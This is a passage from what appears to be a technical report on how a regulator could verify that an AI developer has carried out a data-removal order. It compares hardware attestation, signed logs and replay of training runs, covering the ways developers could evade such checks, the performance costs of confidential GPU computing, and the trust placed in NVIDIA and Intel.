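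That argument assumes that the developer wants a more accurate model. If the developer instead uses false steps to expose one person's record, the researchers' worst-case formula multiplies ε by about 2N√(M/T), where N is the number of records, M the number of false steps and T the total number of steps. In the example, with 52,000 records and 6,500 steps, a single false step would multiply ε by about 1,300. The guarantee would then be worthless for that person. A developer who wants to keep a few specific records in its model after a removal order is closer to this case than to the one the researchers tested.

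A developer can also try again after a failed check, which ends the run but reaches the regulator only if somebody reports it. A run with 20 false steps has about a 12% chance of passing, so a developer who cheats would need about eight attempts on average. Where the hardware supports it, the system can store a permanent failure mark, but the developer may have other machines. The regulator could require a fresh nonce for every attempt and ask the developer to account for each nonce that didn't lead to a certificate.

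### What passes through the enclave

The language-model tests trained only adapters, so the gradients were small. If the example's run changed all 8 billion weights, the GPU would have to send the enclave about 15 GB after every step. Chen and colleagues measured a transfer rate of about 15 GB per second between a GPU and the memory it shares with an Intel confidential virtual machine. At that rate, each transfer would add about a second to a step that takes about 2.5 seconds, and the CPU would still have to update every weight. Transferring the gradients for an adapter a hundredth of the size would take about a hundredth of a second. The largest language models in these tests, GPT-2 medium and RoBERTa large, each have less than a twentieth of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters.

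The trusted component is also larger than "small" suggests. The AMD virtual machine had 64 processors and 512 GB of memory, and it contained a second implementation of the training step, which someone has to review for the regulator. The regulator no longer has to trust NVIDIA's firmware or keys, but it still has to trust AMD or Intel to keep the signing key out of the developer's reach.

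## Whether the signed log covers everything that matters for unlearning

A valid signature shows that a particular run took place, but it doesn't rule out other work by the developer. The regulator therefore has to ask how much of that work the evidence covers.

### From single records to a log

As in ExclaveFL, the regulator can match the output hash of one record with an input hash of the next, working backwards from the model that answers the public. If the developer in the example merges its adapter into the old weights and then quantizes the result, the chain looks like this:

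| Record | Hashes of inputs | Hash of output |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Raw records | Prepared dataset |
| Fine-tuning | Old model, prepared dataset, settings | Adapter |
| Merging | Old model, adapter | Merged model |
| Quantization | Merged model, settings | Served model |
| Answering a prompt | Served model, prompt | Answer |

The chain of signed records shows only where the served model came from. The old model could also be an input to a second job, and if the developer withholds its record, the regulator sees an unbroken chain and no sign of that job.

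Publishing every record would at least stop the developer from altering or withdrawing one later. Records kept only in the developer's own files are weaker evidence. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that removes data from a language model by replaying its training run without that data. The system hashes its models and logs, but the paper acknowledges that this does not protect against a malicious operator who controls both a file and its recorded hash. It suggests adding authenticated logging or outside attestation.

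In Atlas, Spoczynski and colleagues send each record to an append-only Merkle tree. The idea comes from web security, where issuers give websites certificates that prove their identity. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), an experimental specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes public logs in which anyone can spot a certificate that an issuer should not have granted.

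Suppose a log holds four records, A, B, C and D. To prove that it contains C, the log supplies the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The regulator hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the joint hash of A and B, and checks the answer against the published root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. For a million records,

2¹⁹ = 524,288 < 1,000,000 < 2²⁰ = 1,048,576

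so the tree has 20 levels, and a proof takes at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. A list of all the record hashes would take 32 MB. Doubling the size of the log adds only 32 bytes to the proof. A similar proof of at most 21 hashes shows that today's log still begins with everything that was in yesterday's.

These proofs show that a record is in the log. To confirm that the old model's hash appears in no other job, the regulator has to read the whole log or rely on someone who does.

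The log's operator can also cheat. Laurie and colleagues warn that an operator could show different clients different versions of a log, so each log has to count as a trusted third party. Atlas also relies on trusted log operators, and Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors to run some of the logs. That would not suit a regulator investigating the vendor. In the IETF's draft specification *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), outside parties check that a log is working correctly, co-sign its published state and may keep copies of the log. A regulator could be one of those parties.

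No log can force the developer to submit a record. On the web, Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that appears in no log, which would leave issuers little choice but to log them all. Atlas requires a record of every change to a model, and its list of threats includes producers who omit some of what went into one. But its software can only report on the machines where it runs, so a developer who copies the weights to another machine leaves no trace in the log. To put the same pressure on AI developers, users would have to refuse answers from models with no logged history.

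### Proof of Unlearning

Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Proof of Unlearning*, designed a system specifically for deletion requests. In their setting, a person gives data to a company that trains a model and sells predictions from it, and later asks the company to delete one record. The company could cheat in three ways:

- It could present a model that never learned the record, and claim to have removed the record from that one.
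- It could do the unlearning incorrectly, or not at all.
- It could do the unlearning on one copy of the model and go on answering customers from another, which Weng and colleagues call forking.

Inspecting the weights would not expose a forged training history. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues explain that a company can arrive at the same weights with or without a given record, so it can claim that its model came from a dataset that never contained that record. They conclude that the evidence has to cover how the company made the model.

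Weng and colleagues build on a retraining method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The company splits its data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. Within a shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves a submodel after each slice. If a shard has six slices and the unwanted record is in the fifth, the company goes back to the fourth submodel and retrains the fifth and sixth without the record. It doesn't have to retrain the other shards' models. If the record is in the first slice, it has to retrain all six submodels. Weng and colleagues cite speeds of 2.45 to 4.63 times that of retraining from scratch.

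The set-up phase establishes that the company's model learned the data:

1. The data's owner uploads it together with a digest, a short fingerprint of the whole collection. The owner and the company agree on the training program and the starting model.
2. The company trains the model and publishes its hash.
3. The owner sends a test input. The company returns a prediction with a proof that the published model made it.

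In the deletion phase, the owner names the record to delete. The company retrains the affected submodels and publishes the hash of the new model. The owner later sends another test input to check that the company is answering with the new model.

The proofs are signatures from an SGX enclave on the company's server:

- data proof = Signature(list of permitted records, programs that built the list)
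- training proof = Signature(list of permitted records, model hash, training program)
- prediction proof = Signature(prediction, test input, model hash, prediction program)

The list of permitted records links the data proof to the training proof, and the model hash links the training proof to the prediction proof. After a deletion, the enclave signs a new list without the deleted record. A prediction from the old model then carries a hash that traces back to the old list, so the owner can tell that the old model made it.

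### Keeping track of the data in 94 MB

The version of SGX that Weng and colleagues used gave programs only about 94 MB of protected memory, so the data and the submodels stay outside the enclave, each with an authentication code that exposes tampering. The enclave keeps two small structures. One is a cuckoo filter, which stores a 12-bit fingerprint for each permitted record and can delete fingerprints as well as add them. The other is a list with a 52-byte entry for each record. Each entry holds the record's identifier, a mark showing whether the owner has deleted the record, pointers to the record and the submodel, and a random seed.

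The seed prevents the company from bringing back an old submodel. When the enclave saves a submodel, it hashes the submodel together with a fresh seed and keeps the seed secret. When the owner deletes a record, the enclave removes the fingerprint, marks the entry as deleted and erases the seeds of every submodel that the record affected, so those submodels fail the check if the company tries to reload them. The deletion mark is necessary because 12-bit fingerprints sometimes coincide, and the filter wrongly reports about 0.3% of absent records as present. With the mark, the enclave can reject a deleted record even if its fingerprint matches another record's.

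In the tests, Weng and colleagues split about 280,000 shopping records into five shards and trained on one shard of 56,073 records, about as many as the regulator's dataset contains. The filter took 192 KB and the list 2.85 MB. They also compared the filter with a Merkle tree:

| Operation on one record | Cuckoo filter | Merkle tree |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.034 µs | 6.3 µs |
| Look up | 0.035 µs | 12.6 µs |
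| Delete | 0.037 µs | 12.6 µs |

The filter is up to 360 times as fast as the tree, but the time saved is small. Looking up every record in the shard once takes about 2 milliseconds with the filter and 0.7 seconds with the tree. The timings also come from a smaller filter with 8-bit fingerprints, which gives false positives for about 4% of absent records.

The model was a two-layer classifier trained entirely on a CPU, and it reached 95.14% accuracy before the deletion. The method would not work for Llama-3.1-8B, even with the larger memory of a confidential virtual machine, because a language model trained in one piece has no shard to retrain. The linked signatures would still be useful to the regulator because they extend beyond training to the predictions that customers receive.

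Checking every prediction would be tedious for the data's owner, so Weng and colleagues add a second enclave that checks them, logs the results and reports failures. This also lets a regulator audit the company without seeing the data. But both enclaves run on the company's server, and the company could presumably answer some customers without using either. Those customers would notice only if they expected a proof with each answer.

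### Updates after the deletion

A developer can unlearn a record and later train on it again, so Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that a single proof of unlearning is not enough and that the evidence has to cover every later update to the model. In their protocol, the developer proves that each update is correct, whether it adds or removes data, and the user can check through a chain of hashes that the record has not returned to the training set since it was deleted. The protocol uses cryptographic proofs instead of a special chip, and they tested it on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks.

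The protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues gives every record an identifier, so it does not catch a company that adds the same data again under an invented user's name. A public log of all added data could reveal the repetition. But an honest user might hold the same data, and the paper leaves to others the problem of telling the two cases apart.

An undeclared update can also happen mid-run. Liu and Sharma record a short sketch of the weights before and after every step, and the sketch at the end of one step must match the sketch at the start of the next. They prove that any change that preserves the sketch must alter many weights at once, which makes it easier for the random replays to detect. They also tried to train a model to behave differently without changing the sketch, and every attempt that had a meaningful effect failed.

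Their log contains a second kind of hash, which lets a verifier check whether a particular fragment of text was used in training. The regulator could use this to search the developer's later runs for the removed material. The search would miss paraphrases, because their hashes would differ, and any runs without a log.

### Five ways to cheat

The table is based on the assumption that the hardware works as its makers intend, the measurement covers the disk, and the regulator repeats every step exactly.

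| What the developer does | Attested record of the run | Full replay of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the wrong program | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Alters the data | Exposes it, given an independent hash | Exposes it, given an independent copy or hash |
| Leaves material off the list to forget | Misses it | Misses it |
| Keeps an untouched copy of the old model | Misses it | Misses it |
| Serves a different model to the public | Misses it unless the developer also attests its answers | Misses it unless the regulator also re-runs answers |

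A wrong program changes the measurement, and a regulator that runs the approved program itself gets a different model. Detecting altered data depends more on who supplied the records or hash used for the check. If the developer chooses the 52,000 records and reports their hash, a match shows only that the developer used the records it chose. A replay with the developer's records would repeat the alteration. In Weng and colleagues' design, the hash comes from the data's owner, who has no reason to help the company. The regulator could also compute the reference hash itself and include it in the removal order.

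### Material missing from the list

Suppose a regulator orders the removal of one publisher's articles. The developer lists the articles it licensed from the publisher but not the copies it collected from other websites. It then unlearns everything on the list, correctly and under attestation. The record is accurate and a replay matches it, but the model may have learned the articles from the copies.

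Research on verified unlearning mostly sets aside the problem of overlapping or duplicate data. Weng and colleagues assume that a single owner's data do not overlap, and Eisenhofer and colleagues treat identical data from two users as two records, so deleting one leaves the other in place.

To judge whether the list is complete, the regulator needs to know everything the old model learned from. If the developer attested the original training, the regulator can compare the list with the datasets in those records, or have the approved program search them without revealing the rest of the data. The search also has to find near-copies and translations, which comparing hashes would miss. If the old model has no such records, the regulator has to rely on the developer's files and staff, because attesting the deletion run doesn't show what the old model learned from.

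### An untouched copy

The old model is a 15 GB file, and the developer can copy it in minutes. Weng and colleagues exclude copies of data and models from their design because storing them costs money, but storing 15 GB costs almost nothing. If the weights are public, as those of Llama-3.1-8B are, anyone can download the old version again.

No signature can show that the developer has not kept a copy of a file, but the regulator has a better chance of detecting that the developer is using one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "compute accounting", in which a developer produces receipts for all the work in its data centres and shows that they add up to the full capacity. If they do, the developer has had no room for an undeclared run.

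The proposal's main example is a very large training run, which would be hard to hide, but a run that taught the unlearned material back to the model could be much smaller. A developer with 100 H100s has 2,400 GPU-hours a day, and a relearning run of 4.5 GPU-hours would use less than 0.2% of them. The receipts would have to be accurate to within that margin to reveal the run, and they would not cover a GPU rented elsewhere.

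Scher and Thiergart describe another source of evidence, in which individual chips occasionally save a signed hash of the weights in their memory. If a hash matching part of the old model appeared after the removal order, the regulator would know the developer had loaded that part again. Changing a few digits of the weights would change the hash, though, so the developer could disguise the copy unless it also had to explain hashes that match no declared model.

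A key broker that the developer did not control could also make copies of the old model useless by destroying the encryption key, provided the model had only ever existed in encrypted form outside protected hardware. But the developer would have had to adopt this arrangement before training the model, and it would have to trust the broker with its most valuable asset.

### A different model behind the service

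Querying the public service is a poor way to find out which model is behind it. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built a filter that recognizes questions about the records to be removed and answers as a model would if it had never seen them, leaving the model itself unchanged. For requests to remove a whole category, they altered only the model's last layer. In tests on image classifiers, the two methods fooled the usual checks 97.7% and 97.0% of the time.

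Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal activity of the old and new models instead, and their method rejected more than 99% of these deceptions. However, the verifier has to run both models in an environment that reports their internal activity faithfully. The method also doesn't address whether the developer deployed the model it submitted.

Attested serving, in which a measured program signs a record for each answer, would settle that question. In *KNOX* (2026), a regulatory sandbox for generative models, the program hashes the weights once per run, and the input and output once per call. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also measures the weights once, at start-up. Hashing the weights once avoids the long delay that Chantasantitam and colleagues found when signing a single answer. The user then compares the hash of the weights with the last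 hash in the regulator's chain.

The signed log has to cover more than the weights. A filter like the one Zhou and colleagues built would sit in the program around the model, so the regulator has to approve that program too. The developer could also put the deleted material into the hidden instructions sent with each prompt, without changing the weights. A hash of the full input would include those instructions, but users can't check the hash without knowing what the instructions contain. The *Trusted Model Environment* design assumes the owner of a private input publishes a hash of it in advance. The regulator could then inspect the hidden instructions once, and users could compare hashes.

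A regulator that already has the weights could check the service by re-running a sample of its answers, but customers usually can't. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes cryptographic proofs for commercial AI services, points out that customers of a closed model lack the weights, full context and random seed needed to re-run an answer.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) recommends GPUs with trusted execution environments, which let users verify which model is answering. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI offered customers attested answers, although the hardware was already in production use. It estimated that companies could comply with a legal requirement for attested serving within two to three years.

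Such a requirement would have to cover every answer, because otherwise the developer could run one attested server for the regulator and an ordinary one for everyone else. Users' software would have to reject answers without a valid record, as browsers would reject certificates that don't appear in any log.

### Which gaps are peculiar to attestation

Neither attestation nor replay can detect an incomplete list or a hidden copy, because both start from what the developer declares. More secure chips or a larger cluster for repeating the work would not help. An approximate method can also leave some of the material recoverable even when it is executed correctly, because, as Xue and colleagues explain, it only has to produce a model close to one retrained without the data.

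The gaps specific to attestation come from the software that makes the record. A training script on an unmeasured disk, a bug in the hashing code or a mistaken reference value can each lead to a valid signature on a misleading record. A regulator that repeats the run with its own copy of the program avoids all three. Re-running is weaker once the model is in service, because only someone who holds the weights can do it, and only for a sample of the answers, whereas an attested server can give every user a record to check.

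## What attestation costs compared with re-running

Hashing and signing added at most 1.4% to PAL\*M's Llama fine-tuning job, but a developer who doesn't already use confidential mode also has to turn it on, which slows the machine. Researchers' figures for the slowdown in training range from 11% more time to 82 times as much.

### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, multiplied large matrices on a B300, a GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's Hopper generation. With confidential mode on, the GPU reached 99.8% of its normal speed. They also ran 96,000 multiplications without involving the CPU, which took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. Data inside the GPU's protected memory are unencrypted, so the compute units have nothing to decrypt.

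The delays come from moving data into and out of the GPU. Yin and Wang saw the transfer rate fall from 55.5 to 11.3 GB per second when data had to pass through the encrypted staging buffer. A faster CPU with more cores doesn't help much. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that each GPU's encrypted session keeps only about one core busy, and that sixteen threads moved data to the GPU at half the speed of one.

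The slower transfer has little effect on a language model run, because text is small. The example's 52,000 records take up 85 MB, which transfers in less than a hundredth of a second even at 10 GB per second. Loading the 15 GB of weights takes 1.5 seconds instead of about a third of a second, but the program does that only once.

Confidential mode also encrypts the commands that the CPU sends the GPU for each small piece of work, which causes further delay. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per command, up from 3.45, and about 31 microseconds when the GPU belonged to a protected group of eight. According to Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, a training step can involve hundreds to thousands of commands. If each step in the example had 5,000, the extra 12 microseconds per command would add 0.06 seconds,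 or 2.4%, to a step of about 2.5 seconds. That is probably too high for an H100, which is a Hopper GPU, since Verma and Drean found that commands slow down less on Hopper than on Blackwell.

The same delay slows a program severely when each command starts only a tiny amount of work. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sent 181 commands in each 2.6-millisecond step, and confidential mode made it take 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the whole sequence on the GPU and started it with a single command, confidential mode made it take only 1.04 times as long. The slowdown can therefore depend more on the software a developer uses than on the chip.

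Jobs that need several GPUs are slowed further because the GPUs exchange results at every step over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them, and Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic in confidential mode. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption reduced the links' speed by 11% to 18%, depending on the type of transfer, and increased the time for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Verma and Drean report that Blackwell's confidential mode also turns off a feature that lets the switches between GPUs add up numbers in transit. The switches are outside the trusted boundary and can't read encrypted data, so the GPUs have to do the additions themselves.

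### 8.68 times as long, or 13% longer

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southern California measured the largest slowdowns in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They studied the common arrangement in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different records. On four GPUs, confidential training took 8.68 times as long as ordinary training on average, and GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, took 41.6 times as long. On eight GPUs, the average was 16 times and GPT-2-XL took 81.8 times as long.

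The explanation lies in how the GPUs combine their gradients. They form a ring, and each GPU cuts its gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs. With n GPUs, the pieces take n − 1 rounds to travel round the ring and collect everyone's contribution, then n − 1 more to deliver the totals. In each round a GPU encrypts one outgoing piece and decrypts one incoming piece, so every combination requires

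2 phases × (n − 1) rounds × 2 operations = 4(n − 1)

operations on each GPU. That makes 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight. GPT-2-XL combined its gradients in 142 separate batches per training step, so with four GPUs each one had to encrypt or decrypt 1,704 times per step.

Lee and colleagues then reduced the number of batches to nine by making each one larger. GPT-2-XL now took 1.62 times as long as unprotected training on two GPUs and 3.03 times as long on four. The four-GPU figure may be too favourable, because they also report that the change made that run 7.31 times as fast, which would reduce the earlier slowdown of 41.6 times only to 5.7 times.

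Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption in all these multi-GPU runs because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs. Their programs encrypted and decrypted the traffic on the GPUs' ordinary compute units. For language models, running times under the emulation differed by 1.3% on average from those on a real H100 in confidential mode. But that comparison used only one GPU, so it is weak evidence about the encrypted gradient exchange between GPUs, which caused the huge slowdowns.

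Asad and Grunseid had real multi-GPU hardware. They trained models on a server with eight B200s, a Blackwell model, and repeated each run on the same machine with the CPU's and the GPUs' protections switched off:

| Model | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, confidential | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
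| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. Asad and Grunseid summarize the overhead as 10 to 13% and recommend 16-bit numbers. They suggest that 8-bit numbers do worse because the arithmetic gets faster but the exchanges between GPUs don't, so the exchanges take up more of each step. Their timings don't fit this explanation well, since the unprotected 8-bit run was slower than the 16-bit one.

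Several things explain the gap between 8.68-fold and 13%. Blackwell has encryption built into its links, whereas the emulation took compute time away from training. Lee and colleagues could fit only one record at a time on each GPU for GPT-2-XL, so the GPUs spent little time on anything but exchanging gradients, while the B200s did more arithmetic between exchanges, in steps lasting 2 to 18 seconds. NVIDIA later released a protected mode for eight H100s that left the traffic between them unencrypted, so the largest delay in the emulation doesn't arise on the GPUs it was meant to represent.

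The lower figures come with a conflict of interest, though. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing and gains if customers believe it is nearly free. Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells it too, but their results for training are considerably worse. They measured how much throughput (work done per hour) fell on eight GPUs. A loss of 18% means that the same job needs 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22 times as many GPU-hours, so the last column is larger than the one before it:

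| Job | What it trained | Throughput lost | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | All weights | 18.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s | LoRA adapter | 32.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | All weights | 21.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | LoRA adapter | 29.7% | 42% |

Training an adapter requires less arithmetic per step but almost as many commands and exchanges, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. The example has this disadvantage, because Chantasantitam and colleagues trained an adapter. Each figure comes from one run with protection and one without, usually measured over 80 to 100 steps.

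The H200, a Hopper GPU, lost 18% to 32% even though it leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. This also casts doubt on Asad and Grunseid's claim that encrypting that traffic causes the whole training overhead. Verma and Drean found that every exchange between GPUs took roughly 10 microseconds longer on both generations, whatever its size. They suspect the delay comes from set-up work in NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders can't inspect.

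NVIDIA publishes figures only for running models, not for training them. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, though the table there shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. For training, the regulator has only one academic study, which emulated the hardware, and two vendor studies, which used it. A 13% overhead is a fair estimate for a well-tuned run on eight Blackwell GPUs, but a developer who reported 30% or 40% might not be exaggerating.

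### How many GPUs a protected run can use

NVIDIA now offers a setting called Protected PCIe, in which one confidential virtual machine controls eight H100s or H200s and the four switches that connect them. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. Some older papers say that confidential mode can't cover several GPUs, or that the software for it isn't available. Lee and colleagues were right to say so when they ran their tests, but it is no longer true.

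| Hardware | Largest protected group | Traffic between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, ordinary confidential mode | 1 GPU | None |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted |
| B200 or B300 | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside one protected domain, according to NVIDIA |

The owner of a B300 server can also divide its eight GPUs into protected groups of one, two or four. Yin and Wang tested such groups and found that the attestation reports cover neither the routes between the GPUs nor the software on the host machine that programs those routes. In the example the host belongs to the developer, so the regulator would know which GPUs took part but not how the developer had connected them.

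Eight GPUs are enough to fine-tune most models but far too few to train a leading model from scratch. Larger runs use many servers, whose network cards normally read GPU memory directly. On Asad and Grunseid's system, confidential mode blocked this, so data moving between GPUs on different servers had to pass through the CPU and the encrypted staging buffers at both ends. At about 10 GB per second, the gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model would take 1.5 seconds to leave one GPU and another 1.5 seconds to enter the next.

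None of these studies measured a training run that used this route. Lee and colleagues expect the CPUs' encryption to become the main bottleneck once a run needs more than one server. A standard called TDISP would let a GPU and a network card join the protected environment and exchange data directly, but the hardware and drivers it needs were not yet shipping for Asad and Grunseid's system in June 2026.

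NVIDIA's newest answer is to protect a larger group of GPUs together. It says its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of linked machines, has a single security domain that spans all 72 GPUs and runs at close to normal speed. NVIDIA gives no training measurements to support the speed claim, and nobody else appears to have published any by early December 2026. Attestation for so large a group is also unfinished. In the abstract of a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, list among the open problems how to tie separate devices into one trusted system, so that nobody can substitute a different device or relay a report from one elsewhere. They also mention a solution for runs across several machines but don't give its speed.

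### A run of a million GPU-hours

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 GPUs for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. The extra computation for each way of checking the run would be:

| Check | Sum | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation at 13% | 0.13 × 1,000,000 | 130,000 |
| Attestation at 48% | 0.48 × 1,000,000 | 480,000 |
| Full replay | 1 × 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Replay of 2% of the steps | 0.02 × 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

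Attestation takes far less computation than re-running everything, but 6.5 times as much as re-running the 2% sample. By the sampling formula, re-running that sample has a 95% chance of catching a developer with 150 false steps and a 2% chance of catching one with a single false step.

The two methods cost the same when the regulator re-runs 13% of the steps. At that rate, re-running would catch 22 false steps about 95% of the time but miss a single false step 87% of the time, whereas the attested record covers every step. Comparing total costs alone therefore makes re-running look better than it is. A regulator who fears one well-placed false step would have to re-run every step, which costs far more than attestation.

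Replay can also slow down the original run. The rounding method of Srivastava and colleagues, which makes results match across different types of GPU, made training take at least 1.2 times as long and auditing at least 1.3 times. If those ratios held for a run this large, the extra work would be

(1.2 − 1) + 0.02 × 1.3 = 0.226

or 226,000 GPU-hours, of which the developer would spend 200,000 before anyone had checked a single step. At that rate attestation at 13% is cheaper than any amount of replay. The figure of 20,000 holds only if the regulator uses the same type of GPU as the developer, with settings that make training repeatable without slowing it much.

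If a developer already trains in confidential mode, perhaps to protect its weights from theft, its training is slower with or without attestation, so a signed record adds only the hashing. If that overhead stayed at the 1.4% that Chantasantitam and colleagues measured for Llama with data on disk, it would come to 14,000 GPU-hours, less than re-running the 2% sample.

The comparison also depends on how many parties want to check the run. Once the run is over, a second regulator can verify the same signed record in seconds, but a second sampled replay uses another 20,000 GPU-hours unless the regulators trust each other's results. Seven separate sampled replays would use more computation than attestation with a 13% overhead.

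Sampled replay can still be cheaper than attestation, so the case for attestation has to rest on secrecy and speed. With attestation, the regulator doesn't need the weights or the data, and the record is ready when training ends. Attestation does slow the training itself, and a 13% slowdown adds about five and a half days to a six-week run. A full replay on an equally large cluster would take another six weeks.

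Few regulators have such a cluster. A regulator with one eight-GPU server would need 104 days to re-run even the 2% sample, if the model fit on the server, and 14 years to repeat the whole run. Attestation needs no second cluster because all the overhead falls on machines the developer already has, though a developer with a fixed number of GPUs loses that time from its other work.

The 13% figure is a guess at this scale, because Asad and Grunseid measured it on eight GPUs inside one server. A run on 1,000 GPUs would fill 125 such servers, connected by the slow route through the CPUs. For a run this large on hardware with published measurements, the replay figures are more reliable than the attestation figures, because replay doesn't require confidential mode.

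The overhead of checking an ordinary GPU with a small trusted component falls between the two. In the differential privacy tests on small language models, checking 10% of the steps added 4% to 15%, which would be roughly 40,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours here. But each test used one GPU and trained only adapters, so the results are an even weaker guide to a run on 1,000 GPUs.

### The unlearning run on one GPU

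The costs are much smaller in the regulator's actual case. The fine-tuning job took 268 minutes with confidential mode on. Estimating the overhead requires calculating from that figure how long the job would have taken without protection, which is also roughly how long a full replay would take on an unprotected H100.

There are two useful measurements of models running on one GPU. Verma and Drean found an 8% loss of throughput for Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the example, on an H200. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), requests to a model with 7 billion parameters took 21% longer. Neither involved training, so the last row of the table uses the worst loss for an adapter on eight GPUs as a pessimistic assumption:

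| Assumed slowdown | Unprotected run, or full replay | Added by confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| 8% of throughput lost | 247 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 21% longer | 222 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 32.3% of throughput lost | 182 minutes | 87 minutes |

Hashing would add at most four minutes. Re-running a 2% sample of the steps would take about five minutes of GPU time, but the regulator has good reason to reject this, because the sample could miss a single false step at the end that restores the old model. The realistic choice is therefore between attestation, which would add 20 to 90 minutes, and a full replay, which would take three to four hours.

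Attestation uses less computation than re-running under every assumption, but it saves only a few hours on one GPU, which is trivial beside the legal and staff costs of enforcing a removal order. A regulator could reasonably ignore computation and decide based on whether it is willing to handle the deleted records and the weights, and whether it trusts the chip.

The comparison changes if a developer carries out hundreds of removals a year, because the regulator could then replay a random tenth of them in full. Averaged over all removals, this would take 18 to 25 minutes each, which is about as much computation as the lowest estimate for attestation and much less than the others. A developer who cheated once would have a nine in ten chance of escaping detection, so penalties would need to be heavy. The developer would also have to keep the deleted records and the old model for every removal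 until the regulator had announced which ones it would replay.

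## Which companies have to be trusted

When the regulator checks the signed record of the fine-tuning run, it has to trust NVIDIA, Intel, and whoever built the approved software image. It can't look inside the H100 or the processor, so at several points it accepts a statement because a particular company signed it.

The GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA, and the regulator asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. NVIDIA says the service also reports on the certificates behind the reference values. NVIDIA generates those values when it builds each driver and video BIOS, signs them, and hosts them on its own servers. Intel issues the processor's certificates, publishes the revocation lists, and writes the module that isolates the confidential virtual machine. The regulator then compares the virtual machine's measurement with the hash of the approved image, so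 it also has to trust whoever built and published that image.

| Company | What the regulator accepts from it | What it could do if dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Device certificates | Certify a key that belongs to no real GPU |
| NVIDIA | Firmware signatures | Sign firmware that alters results or misreports its own state |
| NVIDIA | Reference values | List the hash of doctored firmware as correct |
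| NVIDIA | Revocation status | Hide a stolen key, or block an honest developer's GPU |
| NVIDIA | Online verification | Pass evidence that should fail |
| Intel | Processor certificates | Sign the record of a run that never took place |
| Image publisher | Hash of the approved image | Include a program that records false hashes |

### How much each company could forge

NVIDIA could forge attestations even if, as it says, it destroys its copies of the private keys it burns into GPUs. It controls the root of the certificate chain, so it could create a new key pair on an ordinary computer and certify it as belonging to an H100. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, notes more generally that nothing in the design of remote attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations together.

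A fake GPU could return weights that still contain the deleted material, and the approved program would record them as the result of the run. The GPU could not forge the whole record on its own, because the hashes of the old model, the data and the new model are in the report signed with Intel's key.

Intel could do more, because it could re-sign a tampered report without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS explains that Intel keeps each processor's root provisioning key in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys, and can therefore derive the private key that certifies a machine's attestation key. CENSUS calls re-signing unlikely, but the regulator could not detect it from the signature. To complete the forgery, the developer would need only a genuine report from some other H100, because the software that ties the two reports together runs in a virtual machine that, in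 this case, never existed.

*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists the assumptions behind today's trusted execution environments, including that nobody, not even the manufacturer, knows the chip's root secret. Intel's design deliberately breaks this assumption for the key that certifies its reports. The paper also warns that a manufacturer could secretly alter a chip's functions during fabrication, a change that no signature check would reveal.

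The image publisher has the easiest opportunity to cheat, but its work is also the easiest to check, because the regulator can rebuild the image from source. If the developer publishes the image and the regulator doesn't rebuild it, the regulator is trusting the company it is supposed to be checking.

### Pressure from governments

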